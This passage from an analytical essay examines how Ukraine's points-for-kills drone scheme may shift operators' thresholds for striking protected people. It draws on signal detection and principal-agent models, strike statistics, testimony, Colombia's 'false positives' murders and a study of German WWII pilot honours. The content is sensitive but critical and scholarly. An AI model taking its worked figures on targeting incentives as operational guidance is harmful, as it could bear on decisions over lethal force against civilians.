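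A reward does more damage when the video is poor. With poor video, where d′ is only 1, an operator with a β of 5 strikes 13% of lawful targets and 1.7% of protected people. If a reward lowers β to 2, those figures rise to 42% and 11.6%, so wrongful strikes increase nearly sevenfold. With clearer video, where d′ is 3, the same drop in β only doubles wrongful strikes, from 2.1% to 4.2% of protected people.

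The operator's expectations also affect the decision to fire. If nine in ten figures in an area are lawful targets, β starts at 5/9 instead of 5. The operator then strikes 24% of the protected people encountered, and 40% after the reward rises. Fewer protected people are present, but each is in much greater danger. This applies to evacuated villages near the front, where a crew may assume that anyone still moving is a soldier.

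### What it would take to restore the old threshold

With a hit worth 4, a β of 5 requires the cost of a wrongful strike to rise from 9 to 24. If every wrongful strike is detected, an extra penalty of 15 for each is enough. If investigators detect only a tenth of them, the extra penalty for each detected strike must be 150, the value of more than 37 hits. The original cost of 9 needs no such adjustment if it represents the operator's own conscience, which does not depend on being caught.

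Officials could instead reward restraint. In the example, sparing a protected person would have to be worth 16, or four times a hit. But restraint is much harder to prove than a strike. Someone would have to verify that the person was protected, and a crew could collect the reward by filming people it never intended to attack.

### Effort that leaves no trace

Before firing, a crew also has to decide how to use its time. It can ask a neighbouring unit who is in the village, watch a figure for another five minutes or move on to a clearer target. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives the standard economic model of this problem. It opens with the dispute over paying teachers for their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. In 1989, a teacher in South Carolina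 gave pupils the answers to improve her performance rating.

In the model, a worker divides attention between several tasks, and how tiring the work is depends only on the total. On a fixed wage, the worker doesn't mind doing a certain amount of work and will divide it however the employer asks. If the employer adds a bonus for the one task it can measure, the worker puts all their attention into that task, because an hour spent on it earns extra money and is no more tiring than an hour spent on anything else.

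Holmstrom and Milgrom apply this to a builder who is remodelling a house. The owner can easily check whether the work finishes on time, but not whether the builder is attentive to detail. If the job is worthless without that attention, the best contract includes no bonus for finishing on time. This holds even if the builder does not mind financial risk.

Here, hits correspond to punctuality and careful identification to attention to detail. Taken literally, the model implies that any reward for hits would end checking, which is too extreme. In the model, attention given to one task is taken entirely from the other, but a few more seconds of clear video help a pilot both recognise a person and hit a target. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that a reward for measured work does less harm, and can even help, when the tasks support each other. But a radio call to the neighbouring unit does not help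 the pilot aim. Crews also have reasons other than points to be careful, just as Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that teachers will teach some thinking skills without extra pay. The more modest prediction is that a reward for hits will reduce checking when a crew is short of time.

When Ukrainian crews neglected infantry in favour of armoured vehicles, officials could raise the points for infantry because they could measure strikes on both. They have no comparable points value to adjust for checking a target carefully.

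Some remedies follow from the model. Holmstrom and Milgrom observe that factories that pay by the piece often inspect quality closely. They also recommend giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. For drones, that would mean giving no points to whoever confirms that a target is lawful. The scheme has moved in the opposite direction by rewarding reconnaissance units for marking targets. Where performance is hard to measure, an employer can use rules in place of rewards, such as a ban on drone strikes without a second person's confirmation.

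### When the score becomes the aim

Goodhart's law is about what happens to the measure itself, rather than the worker's effort, which the multitask model covers. Al-Majdalani (2026), in *Gamified War in Ukraine*, quotes the usual version: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The law is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who was writing about monetary policy in the 1970s.

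When commanders count destroyed vehicles but offer no reward for them, crews choose their targets for military reasons, so a high count probably means they are doing useful work. Once crews can exchange destroyed vehicles for drones, they have a reason to prefer whatever raises the count most easily, and the same total no longer indicates the same military effect. Al-Majdalani expects units to attack targets that earn many points but matter little, and to send several drones at a target other teams are already attacking. The soldier who complained of attacks on disabled vehicles described much the same thing.

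The practices in these examples waste ammunition. The danger to the people targeted is that a video can confirm a death without showing that the person killed was a lawful target. Any scheme that counts bodies has this gap, and Colombian soldiers exploited it when they killed civilians and presented them as guerrillas. Ukraine's video requirement makes such outright fraud harder, but it does less to protect a wounded soldier, whose death may look like any other verified kill.

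Crews can distort a score in this way while knowing that it is only a score. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen is more concerned with people who forget this. *Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) defines value capture in three parts. A person has values that are rich, subtle or still forming. Some larger setting, often an institution, offers a simplified version of them, such as a number. That version then comes to dominate the person's reasoning without the person adapting it. Nguyen describes a couple on a long European holiday who skipped the opera and cancelled dinners with friends because they had not walked enough steps for their fitness trackers.

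Nguyen uses the rankings of American law schools to distinguish this from ordinary perverse incentives. Deans had to chase the rankings or lose donors and applicants, even if their own ideas of a good school never changed. Many prospective students, though, came to treat the ranking as the meaning of "best" and stopped asking what they wanted from a legal education. Governments also worked hard to climb the United Nations' Human Development Index, although nothing concrete depended on their position. By the same reasoning, Ukraine's public rankings could influence commanders even if the points bought nothing.

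In what Nguyen calls "application capture", people still describe their values in the old terms but use a metric to decide whether they have lived up to them. A pilot captured in this way would sincerely say that the aim is to defend the country within the law, but would judge a day's flying by the points. This would be harder to undo than a perverse incentive. Officials can change the behaviour of a pilot who only wants the drones by changing the price list, but a pilot who has adopted the score as a personal standard may keep chasing it after the reward has gone.

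Nguyen does not count people as captured by a score if they treat it as a rough guide and drop it when it stops serving their real purpose. A soldier who told the Guardian that the unit's job was to fulfil the task, not "chase points", appears to use the scheme that way. War also gives soldiers reasons that are hard to forget, above all the lives of their own infantry. The reasons for sparing a stranger in a grainy picture are much easier to forget, and Nguyen's account suggests that a clear number is most likely to make people overlook reasons like these.

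### Rewards that favour restraint

The argument so far assumes that the points reward the wrong thing. Defenders of the scheme can reply that officials choose what to reward, and that pilots were never neutral judges, even without points. Anger, fear and exhaustion also shift a pilot's threshold for firing, and a well-chosen reward could counteract that shift.

The reward for prisoners is the best example of how points can change the decision to fire. Suppose a capture earns ten times as much as a kill. A crew that cares only about points should then choose an attempted capture over a certain kill whenever the capture has more than a 10% chance of success. A soldier who raises his hands near Ukrainian lines becomes much more valuable alive than dead. Felber (2026), in *Ukraine-Krieg*, reports that the state has since added a bonus of almost 2,000 Swiss francs for taking a Russian soldier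 prisoner, as part of a wider army reform that also introduced bonuses for kills. Unlike ePoints, this bonus is cash for the soldiers themselves.

The reward for taking prisoners is a strong incentive but covers few cases. Somebody has to collect the prisoner, so a crew gains almost nothing by sparing a man who surrenders fifteen kilometres behind Russian lines. The reward also doesn't protect civilians, or a wounded soldier whom nobody can reach. Rewards for shooting down drones avoid most of the difficulty because there is nobody on board, and they may draw crews away from doubtful human targets.

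### What the calculations take for granted

The most important assumption is that operators care about points at the moment of firing. Serhii, a soldier in the 110th Mechanised Brigade, told Asia Times that the points had further motivated pilots to strike various types of targets, because the points could be exchanged for drones. His account supports the idea that points affect the choice between a truck and a gun, but it doesn't show that a pilot two seconds from impact accepts weaker evidence. A crew also shares its earnings with the rest of the unit, which makes each hit worth less to the crew. If the pilot gives the points no weight when firing, β stays at 5 and the worked example doesn't change.

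The calculation also assumes that people respond to rewards as the formula prescribes. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* (Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues, 2015) reports that people in experiments do not easily adjust their threshold to the payoffs. It adds that people usually give losses more weight than equal gains and tend to overestimate small probabilities. A one-in-ten chance of a penalty of 150 may therefore deter a pilot more than a guaranteed penalty of 15. It may deter the pilot less if nobody in the unit has seen such a penalty imposed.

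Soldiers can depart from the formula in more dangerous ways. In *Emotional, physiological, biochemical, and behavioral responses to acute stress and uncertainty* (2024), military personnel were tested on deciding whether to shoot. When the images were less clear, they were more inclined to shoot, and they hit more enemies but also more friends. With the values in the worked example, less clear images should have made them hold fire more often. They may have thought missing an enemy was worse than hitting a friend, or uncertainty may simply have made them readier to shoot.

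Sensitivity (d′) may also change. A crew that wants points may train harder and learn to read the video better, which would raise d′ and could offset some of the harm. If the crew hurries from target to target, d′ will fall along with the threshold. The models therefore give good reason to expect more wrongful strikes when hits earn more points and nothing else changes, but they don't show how large the increase would be. To measure it, researchers would need to know how many protected people crews saw and spared, as well as how many they struck, but units have no reason to submit video of people they spared.

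## Strike numbers and testimony under the scheme

Ukrainian officials say that drone crews kill more Russian soldiers when each kill earns more points. Mykhailo Fedorov made the strongest version of this claim to TIME in the spring of 2025, a few weeks after he raised the reward for killing a soldier from four points to six. "The kill count doubled in a month," he said (Shuster, *How Ukraine Gamified Drone Warfare*, 2025).

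That would be a huge response to a 50% increase in points. Shuster's article gives no counts for the two months, and none of the other published lists of point values includes a value of four, so outsiders can't date the change or check its effect. The claim isn't absurd, though, because a crew that switches from trucks to soldiers can kill many more soldiers without becoming less careful about whom it attacks.

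### After the reward doubled

In September 2025, the government doubled the reward for killing or injuring a soldier, according to Digital State UA, and units reported more than 18,000 soldiers "eliminated" that month. The Guardian gives the same number as killed or wounded, so "eliminated" evidently covers both. Both sources report that the figure was twice that of October 2024, and the Guardian attributes the increase partly to the higher reward.

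This comparison spans eleven months, nearly all of them before the change, and begins when the scheme had barely started. The total for the year gives a better baseline. ArmyInform's *Nearly 820,000 Targets Hit and 240,000 Russians Eliminated* (2026) implies an average of 20,000 soldiers a month in 2025, so the first month of the doubled reward was slightly below average. The large increase came later. In December crews struck more than 33,000 soldiers, according to ArmyInform's *Record ‘ePoints’* (2026). Perhaps crews needed a few months to respond, or perhaps something else drove the winter figures. (If the reward had already doubled in May, as Barker reports, September tells us nothing about its effect.)

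### What the 2026 hits consist of

Total hits then rose much faster. Компьютерное Обозрение's *Сили оборони України з початку року уразили понад 2 млн ворожих цілей* (2026) reports the ministry's monthly figures of about 105,800 in January, 157,200 in March, 200,220 in June and 257,264 in October.

Many of these targets were unmanned. The count includes enemy drones shot down as well as strikes on personnel, vehicles, weapons and shelters, according to the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit*. The ministry's *Ukraine’s Defence Forces have neutralized over 400,000 russian drones* (2026) reports that units hit 408,000 Russian drones in under ten months of 2026. They hit 32,000 in all of 2025. Ukrinform's *Сили оборони цьогоріч уразили дронами понад 2 мільйони ворожих цілей* (2026) reports that the two million targets hit by mid-November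 included over 320,000 soldiers killed or badly wounded.

Dividing these totals by the length of each period gives rough monthly averages:

| Targets hit in an average month | 2025 | 2026, to mid-November |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers | 20,000 | 30,000 |
| Enemy drones | 3,000 | 42,000 |
| Everything else | 46,000 | 117,000 |
| **All hits** | **68,000** | **189,000** |

Only about one in twelve of the additional hits were on soldiers, while about one in three were on drones. The categories may differ slightly between years. For instance, the ministry's 2025 figure covers "strike and reconnaissance" drones and may leave out some types counted in 2026. But the difference is too large for definitions alone to explain.

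Casualties also did not rise as fast as hits during 2026. Crews struck over 33,000 soldiers in December 2025 and, according to The Washington Post, 35,200 in April 2026, yet the monthly average for 2026 was about 30,000. If crews were firing at people on ever weaker evidence, one might expect casualties to rise with hits, but they could have stayed level anyway if fewer Russians were exposed. The rise in hits from 105,800 to 257,264 is therefore very weak evidence of how crews decide to attack a person.

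### Other reasons for the increase

More drones mean more strikes, whatever the pilots' motives. The scheme supplies many of the drones, and Fedorov described the result to the Guardian as "a self-reinforcing cycle" in which killing infantry earns drones that kill more infantry. Points can therefore raise the death toll without affecting anyone's judgment, because a pilot with twenty drones instead of ten will kill more people even if they demand the same evidence as before.

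The Post notes that Russian losses tend to rise in autumn and winter, when there is less foliage to hide in. The season could also explain a good part of the increase between September and December 2025, but it cannot explain why total hits kept rising through the following summer.

Russian tactics changed in the same period. Brave1's director, Andrii Hrytseniuk, told the Post that Russian forces had pulled their equipment back from the front and come to rely on small groups of infantry, and that this shift was the reason for the higher reward. If so, crews would have killed more infantry even at the old reward, because infantry were what they found. A comparison of the months before and after the increase therefore reflects the change in tactics as well as the change in reward.

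More units also joined the scheme, and each added strikes to the count that it would have made anyway. This can't have mattered as much by 2026, when most drone units already took part.

Finally, units had a growing reason to report their hits, because filming and submitting a strike takes effort and a doubled reward makes that effort more worthwhile. The army also changed its record-keeping early in 2026, when it introduced Mission Control, a part of DELTA in which units log their missions. Within about two months the system was running in all corps, according to Ukraine's Ministry of Defence in *Two months since the launch of Mission Control within the DELTA ecosystem*. Monthly entries rose from about 196,000 at the start of the year to more than 1.8 million in September, according to Ukrinform's *У Mission Control за вересень зафіксували понад 1,8 мільйона виконаних місій* (2026).

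That is a ninefold increase in records, while hits grew less than two and a half times. The largest monthly jump in hits came in March, at about the time Mission Control reached the whole army. March has three more days than February, but hits per day still rose by 35%. Units already needed video to claim points, so the new system may have added nothing to the official count, but the timing is still a reason for caution.

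### Data that could separate the causes

Monthly national totals can't be used to separate these explanations, but Ukraine probably has records that could. In February 2026, Deputy Defence Minister Yuriy Myronenko said that officials could see every effective mission and also wanted to see the ineffective ones, according to Ukrinform's *Mission Control system records more than 2,800 strikes per day*. Some months later, the Ministry of Defence stated in *Mission Control data* that the system recorded every combat mission, including what had failed and why.

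With access to those records, researchers could make several comparisons:

- Daily strikes on infantry and on vehicles around the date of a price change. Weather, drone deliveries and Russian tactics rarely change overnight, so a sudden shift towards the target that had become more valuable would point to the price.
- Units that joined early and units that joined late. Lasar's Group, one of the strongest drone units, refused to take part when the scheme began in August 2024 and joined only at the end of the year.
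- Hits per flight. If a unit makes twice as many hits from twice as many flights, supply is the likely cause.
- Hits claimed and missions logged. If claims rise faster than flights do, crews may have become better at hitting, or merely better at documenting hits.

None of these comparisons would show whether crews had begun to strike on weaker evidence. To test this, researchers could take strike videos from before and after a change in the points awarded, remove the dates, and have experienced pilots or military lawyers grade how clearly each target was an enemy soldier still in the fight. A larger share of doubtful targets after an increase would be strong evidence that the points had affected judgment, provided the cameras had not become worse.

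The videos would still leave out the people crews decided to spare. Mission Control might record some of these cases if crews have to log why they break off an attack, but it is unclear from the ministry's announcements whether the form has a field for this.

There may be no study yet of whether points change the number of wrongful strikes. Al-Majdalani would have good reason to cite one but does not, and the ministry's published totals have no category for such strikes.

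### Who benefits from the figures

The people who publish the strike numbers have a stake in them. Fedorov proposed the scheme, which senior officers rejected as "insane" in 2023, and later won the president's backing for it. In January 2026 he and the president honoured the highest-scoring units of the year and the manufacturers whose drones had killed the most Russians. That same month Zelensky called 50,000 Russian losses a month the "optimal level" and told the defence ministry, which reports the losses, to achieve it.

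Manufacturers also use the scores. In a notice published by sUAS News as *New General Cherry's numbers by Delta are hard* (2026), the Ukrainian drone maker General Cherry advertised first place in the June 2026 ranking and more than 20,000 targets destroyed that month, roughly a tenth of the national total. The notice reads, "The scoreboard doesn't lie." The ministry says the data help the state divide its orders among manufacturers, so a high ranking can be worth a lot of money. The government also has data to sell. Averre reports that Britain and Denmark have gained access to a Ukrainian platform that trains AI on battlefield images, most of them from DELTA.

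These interests do not make the counts false. Units have to produce video, and the unit founder who first showed Shuster the rankings called them an "antidote" to the inflated reports that units used to send to headquarters. Distortion is more likely to come from which figures officials release and how they describe them. For example, a target reported as "hit" may not have been destroyed. Emil Kastehelmi of the Black Bird Group, a Finnish organisation that analyses the war, told the Post that Ukraine's casualty reports don't separate the dead from the wounded, and that some of the wounded may return to the front.

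### Twenty hours in Kherson

Testimony can describe what the totals leave out, such as how long a crew watched someone before attacking. Ken Harbaugh, a former US Navy pilot, spent 20 hours in a bunker in Kherson in June 2025 with three soldiers of the 34th Coastal Defence Brigade. He calls the drone pilot Adama in his account for The Atlantic, *Inside the Deadly Game of Drone Warfare* (Harbaugh, 2025).

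Soon after they arrived, two Russian soldiers crossed the Dnieper on jet skis and landed nearby. Several teams launched drones and competed for the kill. Every team in the area had two good reasons to kill the men quickly: special forces soldiers were worth especially many points that day, and Russian raiders used these crossings to hunt drone crews. The response looks like the pile-up of drones on a valuable target that critics of the scheme predict, but the danger to the crews could also explain it.

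Later the crew noticed anti-drone netting in the window of a bombed-out house. Adama flew a drone into the window, hoping to flush out anyone inside, and a Russian soldier ran out of the back. The crew had guessed correctly, but they attacked before they knew who was there. Netting is decent evidence of soldiers, though civilians who live under drone attack might hang it too.

Harbaugh asked why Adama didn't send another drone after the soldier. "I want to see where he takes us," Adama replied. The crew followed the soldier for four hours, until he entered a building with hidden sandbags and fresh vehicle tracks outside. Adama arranged an attack with a neighbouring unit. The first drone blew a hole in the sandbags and the second flew in, setting off what the crew took to be stored munitions.

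A pilot who wanted points as quickly as possible would have attacked at once, since the man could easily have escaped. Waiting made military sense because it revealed an occupied position, but it could also earn more points. We can't tell from the episode which reason moved Adama, and he may never have had to choose between them. The episode shows that an FPV crew sometimes has hours to watch, consult others and change its plan, unlike the pilot whose picture breaks up seconds before impact.

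The crew then counted "one confirmed kill, probably more", although nobody had seen a body. When Harbaugh asked how they could be sure, Adama pointed to the size of the explosion, then entered the kill in a spreadsheet. This was the crew's own tally, and reviewers in Kyiv might have refused to credit a death inside a building. Harbaugh does not report whether the unit claimed points for it.

The same crew did not always follow the points list. It used a drone on a Russian flag that it suspected was bait, and no published list gives points for flags. Harbaugh thought the points mainly gave pilots bragging rights, and wrote that pilots could exchange them for boots or electric kettles. Official accounts describe only purchases by units, so he may be describing how this unit shared out what it had bought.

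### What commanders and visitors saw

Yuriy Fedorenko, who commands the Achilles drone regiment, told the Guardian that the scheme did not amount to gamification, because his soldiers sometimes had orders to destroy targets worth few points. If a commander can send a crew after a low-scoring target that threatens the infantry, points do not control the choice of mission. But Fedorenko was talking about which lawful target to attack first. An order to attack a supply truck instead of a tank gives the pilot no guidance on what to do if the man beside the truck turns out to be wounded.

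The video that Fedorov showed Shuster is closer to that problem. A drone with a thermal camera had found a figure in a field or forest at night, and Shuster thought it looked more like a white blob than a human being. The figure seemed to freeze. The drone dropped its explosive, and Fedorov remarked, "That's six points." The crew may have known much more than the clip showed. A reconnaissance drone might, for instance, have followed the man from a Russian trench. But someone watching only the clip could hardly have told a soldier who was ready to fight from one who was badly hurt.

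Shuster also reports that some units had begun experimenting with drones whose software determines when to fire, and that units could use these drones in the scheme. "A kill is a kill," Fedorov said, meaning that the reward is the same whether a person or a program makes the final decision.

Soldiers describe the points as a motive. The founder who praised the rankings told Shuster that they gave tired people an extra push when patriotism alone no longer kept them going. Pavlo Yelizarov, the commander of Lasar's Group, had objected that a professional army should have its own ways to judge strikes, motivate its forces and distribute drones. He also feared that the rankings would show the Russians which units to attack first. He conceded that the scheme had made Ukraine's drone warfare more efficient, and his group became a regular on the leaderboard. Shuster reports no objection from him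 about the treatment of the people in the videos.

Sir Rich Knighton, the head of the British armed forces, visited two Ukrainian headquarters in the summer of 2026 and wrote about them in the Heywood Quarterly. Parker (2026) summarises his article for The Times in *UK defence chief goes close to Ukraine ‘kill zone’*. At one headquarters, a large screen in the centre of the wall showed the number of Russians killed that day, week and month. Assessors checked each claim before adding it, and the total rose by eight in the two hours Knighton was there. He admired the Ukrainians' resolve, but the scoring made him uncomfortable. The Times reports his concern as the "gamification of killing" in the headline but as "glamorification" in the text. These are different complaints, because killing can be turned into a contest without being made glamorous.

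Knighton's unease carries some weight because he is a professional soldier and a supporter of Ukraine. However, he was reacting to what he saw in a headquarters, and he did not report seeing a crew make a bad decision. His description of the screen is more useful, because it shows that the score was in view while people there worked. That makes it harder to believe that they thought about points only when ordering equipment.

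### Who gets to testify

Most of these witnesses come from units that do well under the scheme. The ten highest scorers of 2025 included Achilles, Lasar's Group and the drone battalion of the 59th Brigade, which The Philadelphia Inquirer visited for *Drone units competition awards e-points for the most kills* (2025). The Atlantic introduced Harbaugh's hosts as one of Ukraine's most lethal units. Such units attract reporters, have staff to receive them, and often depend on donations that good publicity brings in. Shuster describes commanders who appeared on talk shows and printed their unit's logo on T-shirts.

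Crews near the bottom of the rankings would probably describe the scheme differently. So would pilots who have left the army, Russian soldiers who tried to surrender to a drone, and civilians who live within drone range. Reporters have found a few critics, such as the pilot who compared the scheme to the Premier League, but they complained about unfairness and wasted effort.

The pilots' silence about wrongful strikes is hard to interpret. A pilot who admitted to firing on weaker evidence for points would be confessing a possible war crime to a reporter. Many pilots also could not answer accurately if they tried. Nobody experiences the amount of evidence they require as a number, so an operator who had come to require less might still sincerely say that he attacks only people he believes to be soldiers.

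### Reported gaming of the scheme

Documented cases of units inventing kills are hard to find. The ministry says its single system of records and verification rules out duplicates. That may be largely true of double credit for one hit, since reviewers can compare times and places. Soldiers have also told reporters about quarrels over credit and attacks on already disabled vehicles. The hits in those cases were real, but the ministry's claim about duplicates does not cover them.

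The lack of proven fraud is weak evidence that no fraud occurs, because units have little reason to expose their own false claims and the ministry has little reason to publicise those it catches. The ministry could settle much of the doubt by publishing the share of submissions that reviewers reject, with their reasons. Including a category for strikes that looked unlawful would be even more informative.

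### A procurement system or a game

Al-Majdalani and Joe Murphy, a researcher at the University of Edinburgh, draw opposite conclusions from much the same facts. Writing in *International Politics* in 2026, Murphy argues that the scheme is best understood as an innovation in procurement and logistics. Scholars began comparing drone warfare to video games when they studied American strikes during the "war on terror", and he thinks the comparison is misleading for Ukraine, which is fighting a war of attrition and urgently needs equipment. He sees the points as an army's response to digital warfare, not its cause. He accepts that the scheme raises real moral, psychological and legal questions.

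Foreign officers' interest in the scheme supports him. An American officer in Wiesbaden, impressed by the delivery time, told Shuster that the US Army can take years to order and deploy a new weapon, while Ukraine's marketplace had cut the wait to about a week. The Lieber Institute's *Ready Soldier One*, a legal analysis published at West Point, adds that a quick official channel removes the need for units to find weapons elsewhere, so the state can vet what they use. It also argues that a points system can encourage soldiers to obey the law of armed conflict, provided its designers build it within that law.

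Al-Majdalani agrees that the scheme reorganises procurement, but thinks it also produces battlefield data and distributes recognition, with points linking all three. He worries mainly about what the army will come to regard as success. Units with high totals look effective, while those that hold an exposed position, repair equipment or carry supplies can look idle. Units that specialise in what the scheme rewards may be badly prepared when they need to do something else. He therefore wants officials to debate each change in the point values as a strategic decision. His warnings about wasted drones and duplicate kills are predictions, and he documents no case of either.

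The scheme can be both a procurement system and an incentive. A procurement system could allocate drones by need, for example by sending more to the units that face the most attackers. Ukraine's scheme gives them to the units that prove the most hits, which makes it an incentive by design. Fedorov, who invented the scheme, told Shuster that he wanted "to gamify" the war, so he did not see the two purposes as conflicting.

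Murphy's argument weakens the suspicion that crews kill for fun, but it does less to answer the worry about their judgment. A pilot can take the war entirely seriously and still accept a doubtful target because the unit is running out of drones. This pressure may be greatest where Murphy's argument is strongest, in units that need points to keep flying, because they have more to lose by letting a doubtful target go than well-equipped units do.

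## Other armed forces that have rewarded kills

In the 2000s the Colombian army rewarded its soldiers for killing guerrillas. Soldiers in many parts of the country then murdered civilians, reported them as guerrillas killed in combat and collected the rewards. Colombians call these victims "false positives". Economists, prosecutors and a special tribunal have all studied the killings, making this the best-documented case of how a reward for kills can go wrong.

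### How Colombian soldiers earned rewards

Álvaro Uribe became president of Colombia in 2002, after a campaign dominated by the war with the FARC and ELN guerrillas. He enlarged the army and gave soldiers stronger incentives to fight. *The Perils of High-Powered Incentives* (Acemoglu, Fergusson and colleagues, 2020) reports that many of the rewards were informal, such as leave, medals, promotions and training courses. A soldier told Philip Alston, a UN investigator, that a killing earned 15 days of leave, and that soldiers tried to "earn" time off as important holidays approached. Another soldier described a sergeant who was rewarded with a trip to the United States for a human rights course and resumed the killings when he returned.

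A secret army directive of November 2005 added a price list for killing or capturing guerrillas, seizing weapons and sharing information. The money was meant for outside informants, but the directive did not exclude soldiers, and some of them collected it. The directive allowed at most 15 rewards for top guerrilla leaders but set no limit for ordinary fighters. A unit did not need a superior's approval before an operation, and after a killing it could produce the intelligence that justified it.

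Human Rights Watch, which Acemoglu and colleagues quote, found that soldiers and officers abducted their victims or lured them to remote places, shot them and put weapons on the bodies. They typically chose people on the margins of society, such as petty criminals, the homeless and the mentally ill. Soldiers had kept some of the weapons from earlier operations, without registering them, for this purpose. The staging was sometimes careless. Photographs published by the magazine *Semana* showed one victim with his boots on the wrong feet, and another with a finger on the trigger of a gun that, according to forensic tests, had not been fired.

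The killings became a national scandal in 2008, when the press reported that the army had abducted and murdered 22 men from Soacha, a town on the edge of Bogotá. The government then changed the directive, dismissed senior officers and created a special unit of prosecutors.

### Ambitious colonels and weak courts

Acemoglu and colleagues explain the murders with a version of the multitask model. An officer can put effort into killing real guerrillas or into producing false ones. Superiors see a single total, in which a false kill counts for a fraction α of a real one. Where nobody investigates, α is close to 1. Where a court would expose the fraud, it is close to 0. In the simplest case, in which neither kind of effort makes the other harder or easier, the effort that goes into false kills is:

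a = (π × s × α) / c

Here, s is the size of the reward, π is how much the officer cares about it, and c is how quickly producing false kills becomes burdensome. Doubling the reward doubles the effort that goes into murder, unless α is zero.

Both π and α varied across Colombia. The army nearly tripled in size during the decade and ran short of generals, so it put colonels in charge of many brigades. Promotion from colonel to general is the hardest step in a Colombian officer's career, which gave these commanders a strong reason to want high kill counts. One colonel confessed to 57 false positives and described a brigade commander, also a colonel, who set killing quotas and wanted his brigade to rank first in rebels killed. After a general took over the brigade and investigated, its reported kills fell from 181 to 60 a year.

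To test the model more widely, Acemoglu and colleagues compared 893 municipalities from 2000 to 2010, treating 2003 to 2008 as the reward period. Their data on false positives came from CINEP, a Jesuit organisation that had recorded cases using the press and reports from local clergy. They measured the weakness of the courts by the share of complaints against public officials in 1995–1999 that concerned judicial staff, and ambition by the share of local brigades under a colonel. They tested whether killings rose more during the reward period in places with weaker courts or more colonels, after allowing for lasting differences between places and for national trends.

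| Extra change during the reward period | False positives | Real guerrillas killed |
|---|---|---|
| Where courts were weaker | 0.159 (0.039) | −0.061 (0.088) |
| Where colonels commanded more brigades | 0.032 (0.016) | 0.043 (0.024) |

The figures are coefficients for the logarithm of one plus the number of incidents, with standard errors in brackets. An estimate at least about twice its standard error is unlikely to be due to chance. Where courts were weak, soldiers killed more civilians but not more guerrillas. That counts against the explanation that civilians died as a by-product of harder fighting, which should have killed more guerrillas too.

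Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that there would have been about 10% fewer incidents with the best courts everywhere, and about 7% fewer with generals in every brigade. Neither change would have altered the number of guerrillas killed by much more than 2%, so stricter checks would have made the army only slightly less effective against them.

The result for courts is more robust than the result for colonels, which shrinks when each municipality is allowed its own trend and is not statistically significant without the control variables. The economists say that these are not causal effects. Both estimates are small compared with the national change. The average municipality had 0.022 false-positive deaths a year before 2003, 0.207 during the reward period and 0.008 afterwards. Deaths of real guerrillas fell from 1.27 to 0.87 between the first two periods. The rewards may explain much of the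 ninefold rise in false-positive deaths, but they applied to the whole country at once, so comparing municipalities cannot measure their overall effect.

The quick fall after 2008 suggests that most of the soldiers involved had been responding to the reward and had not come to value a high count for its own sake, as Nguyen's idea of value capture predicts they would. But the government dismissed officers and strengthened prosecutions at about the same time, so the fall doesn't show that removing the reward alone would have been enough.

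While the rewards lasted, they also seem to have damaged the institutions that were supposed to catch the fraud. Local courts got worse in places with more colonels, where Acemoglu and colleagues found no discernible improvement in security. They also cite cases of officers who corrupted or obstructed the courts.

### How many people died

Colombia's Special Jurisdiction for Peace (JEP) is a tribunal created under the 2016 peace agreement with the FARC. JEP (2021) put the number of victims from 2002 to 2008 at 6,402 or more. The news report *More than 7,800 Colombian civilians murdered by military* gave the updated figure of 7,837 in April 2026. The tribunal added another 124 victims in November, bringing the total to 7,961, according to El Espectador's *JEP eleva a 7.961 las víctimas de falsos positivos* (2026).

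The new totals cover 1990 to 2016, so part of the increase in the count since 2021 comes from the longer period. *Expresidente Uribe reaccionó a 7.837 falsos positivos y arremetió contra Iván Cepeda* (Panza, 2026) reports Uribe's objection that he was not president for 18 of those years. He is right about the dates, but almost all of the 6,402 killings in the earlier count happened during his presidency.

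The tribunal has established the time, place and manner of far fewer deaths. Radio Santa Fe's *JEP identifica a 10 generales retirados del Ejército como máximos responsables* (2026) gives 2,702 for 2002 to 2008, with a peak of 856 in 2007. The tribunal attributed the early killings to several causes, including hostility to supposed guerrilla sympathisers and collusion with paramilitary groups. It found that from 2005 a de facto policy of treating combat kills as the main sign of success spread the practice across the country. This finding rests largely on military documents and testimony, so it supports the economists' account with a different kind of evidence. The tribunal also named ten retired generals among those most responsible, which corrects an impression the economists' work might leave that the trouble lay mainly with colonels.

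In one of its samples, JEP (2025) examined 796 deaths that 19 army units on the Caribbean coast had reported as combat results between 2002 and 2008. It found that 604 of them, almost 76%, were unlawful killings, which shows how unreliable the army's own count was.

These figures also show that the economists' data, which contain only 1,181 false-positive deaths for 2000 to 2010, omit most of the murders. Some of the missing murders may be wrongly counted as guerrilla deaths. That makes the fall in guerrilla deaths hard to interpret, but it probably doesn't undermine the finding about courts. Undetected murders should be most common where courts were weak, which would make guerrilla deaths appear to rise there, but the data show no such rise.

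### Public praise for German fighter pilots

Colombian soldiers could earn leave, money or promotion for kills. *Killer Incentives* (Ager, Bursztyn and colleagues, 2022) studied whether praise alone can change what people do in combat. It covered 5,081 German fighter pilots of the Second World War, each of whom had shot down at least one aircraft.

The German armed forces published a daily bulletin on the radio and in the press. It occasionally honoured a soldier by name, for example when a pilot reached a round number of "victories", or enemy aircraft shot down. Only about 60 fighter pilots received a mention. The pilots cared a great deal about status. Werner Mölders, one of the leading aces, agreed to attend three days of meetings in Berlin only if his rival Adolf Galland was grounded during that time.

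Pilots in one squadron share the same weather and the same enemies, so their results rise and fall together whoever receives an honour. Ager and colleagues therefore studied former peers, who had once flown in the honoured pilot's squadron but had since moved elsewhere. For comparison, they used the former peers of pilots with similar records whom the bulletin could have mentioned but didn't.

After a real mention, former peers shot down about 0.46 more aircraft a month than expected from the comparison group. Their risk of dropping out of the records, which usually meant death, roughly doubled. Nothing similar happened after the imaginary mentions. The honour did not affect a former peer's material benefits, so Ager and colleagues attribute the change to personal rivalry. The few surviving flight logs suggest that pilots flew more combat missions after a peer's mention. They also ran a higher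 risk for each victory, presumably because they went after aircraft they would previously have left alone.

The effect differed with skill:

| | Average pilots (lower 80%) | Best pilots (top 20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean victories a month | 0.50 | 2.41 |
| Extra victories a month after a peer's mention | 0.23 | 1.01 |
| Risk of loss multiplied by | 2.6 | 1.8 (not statistically significant) |

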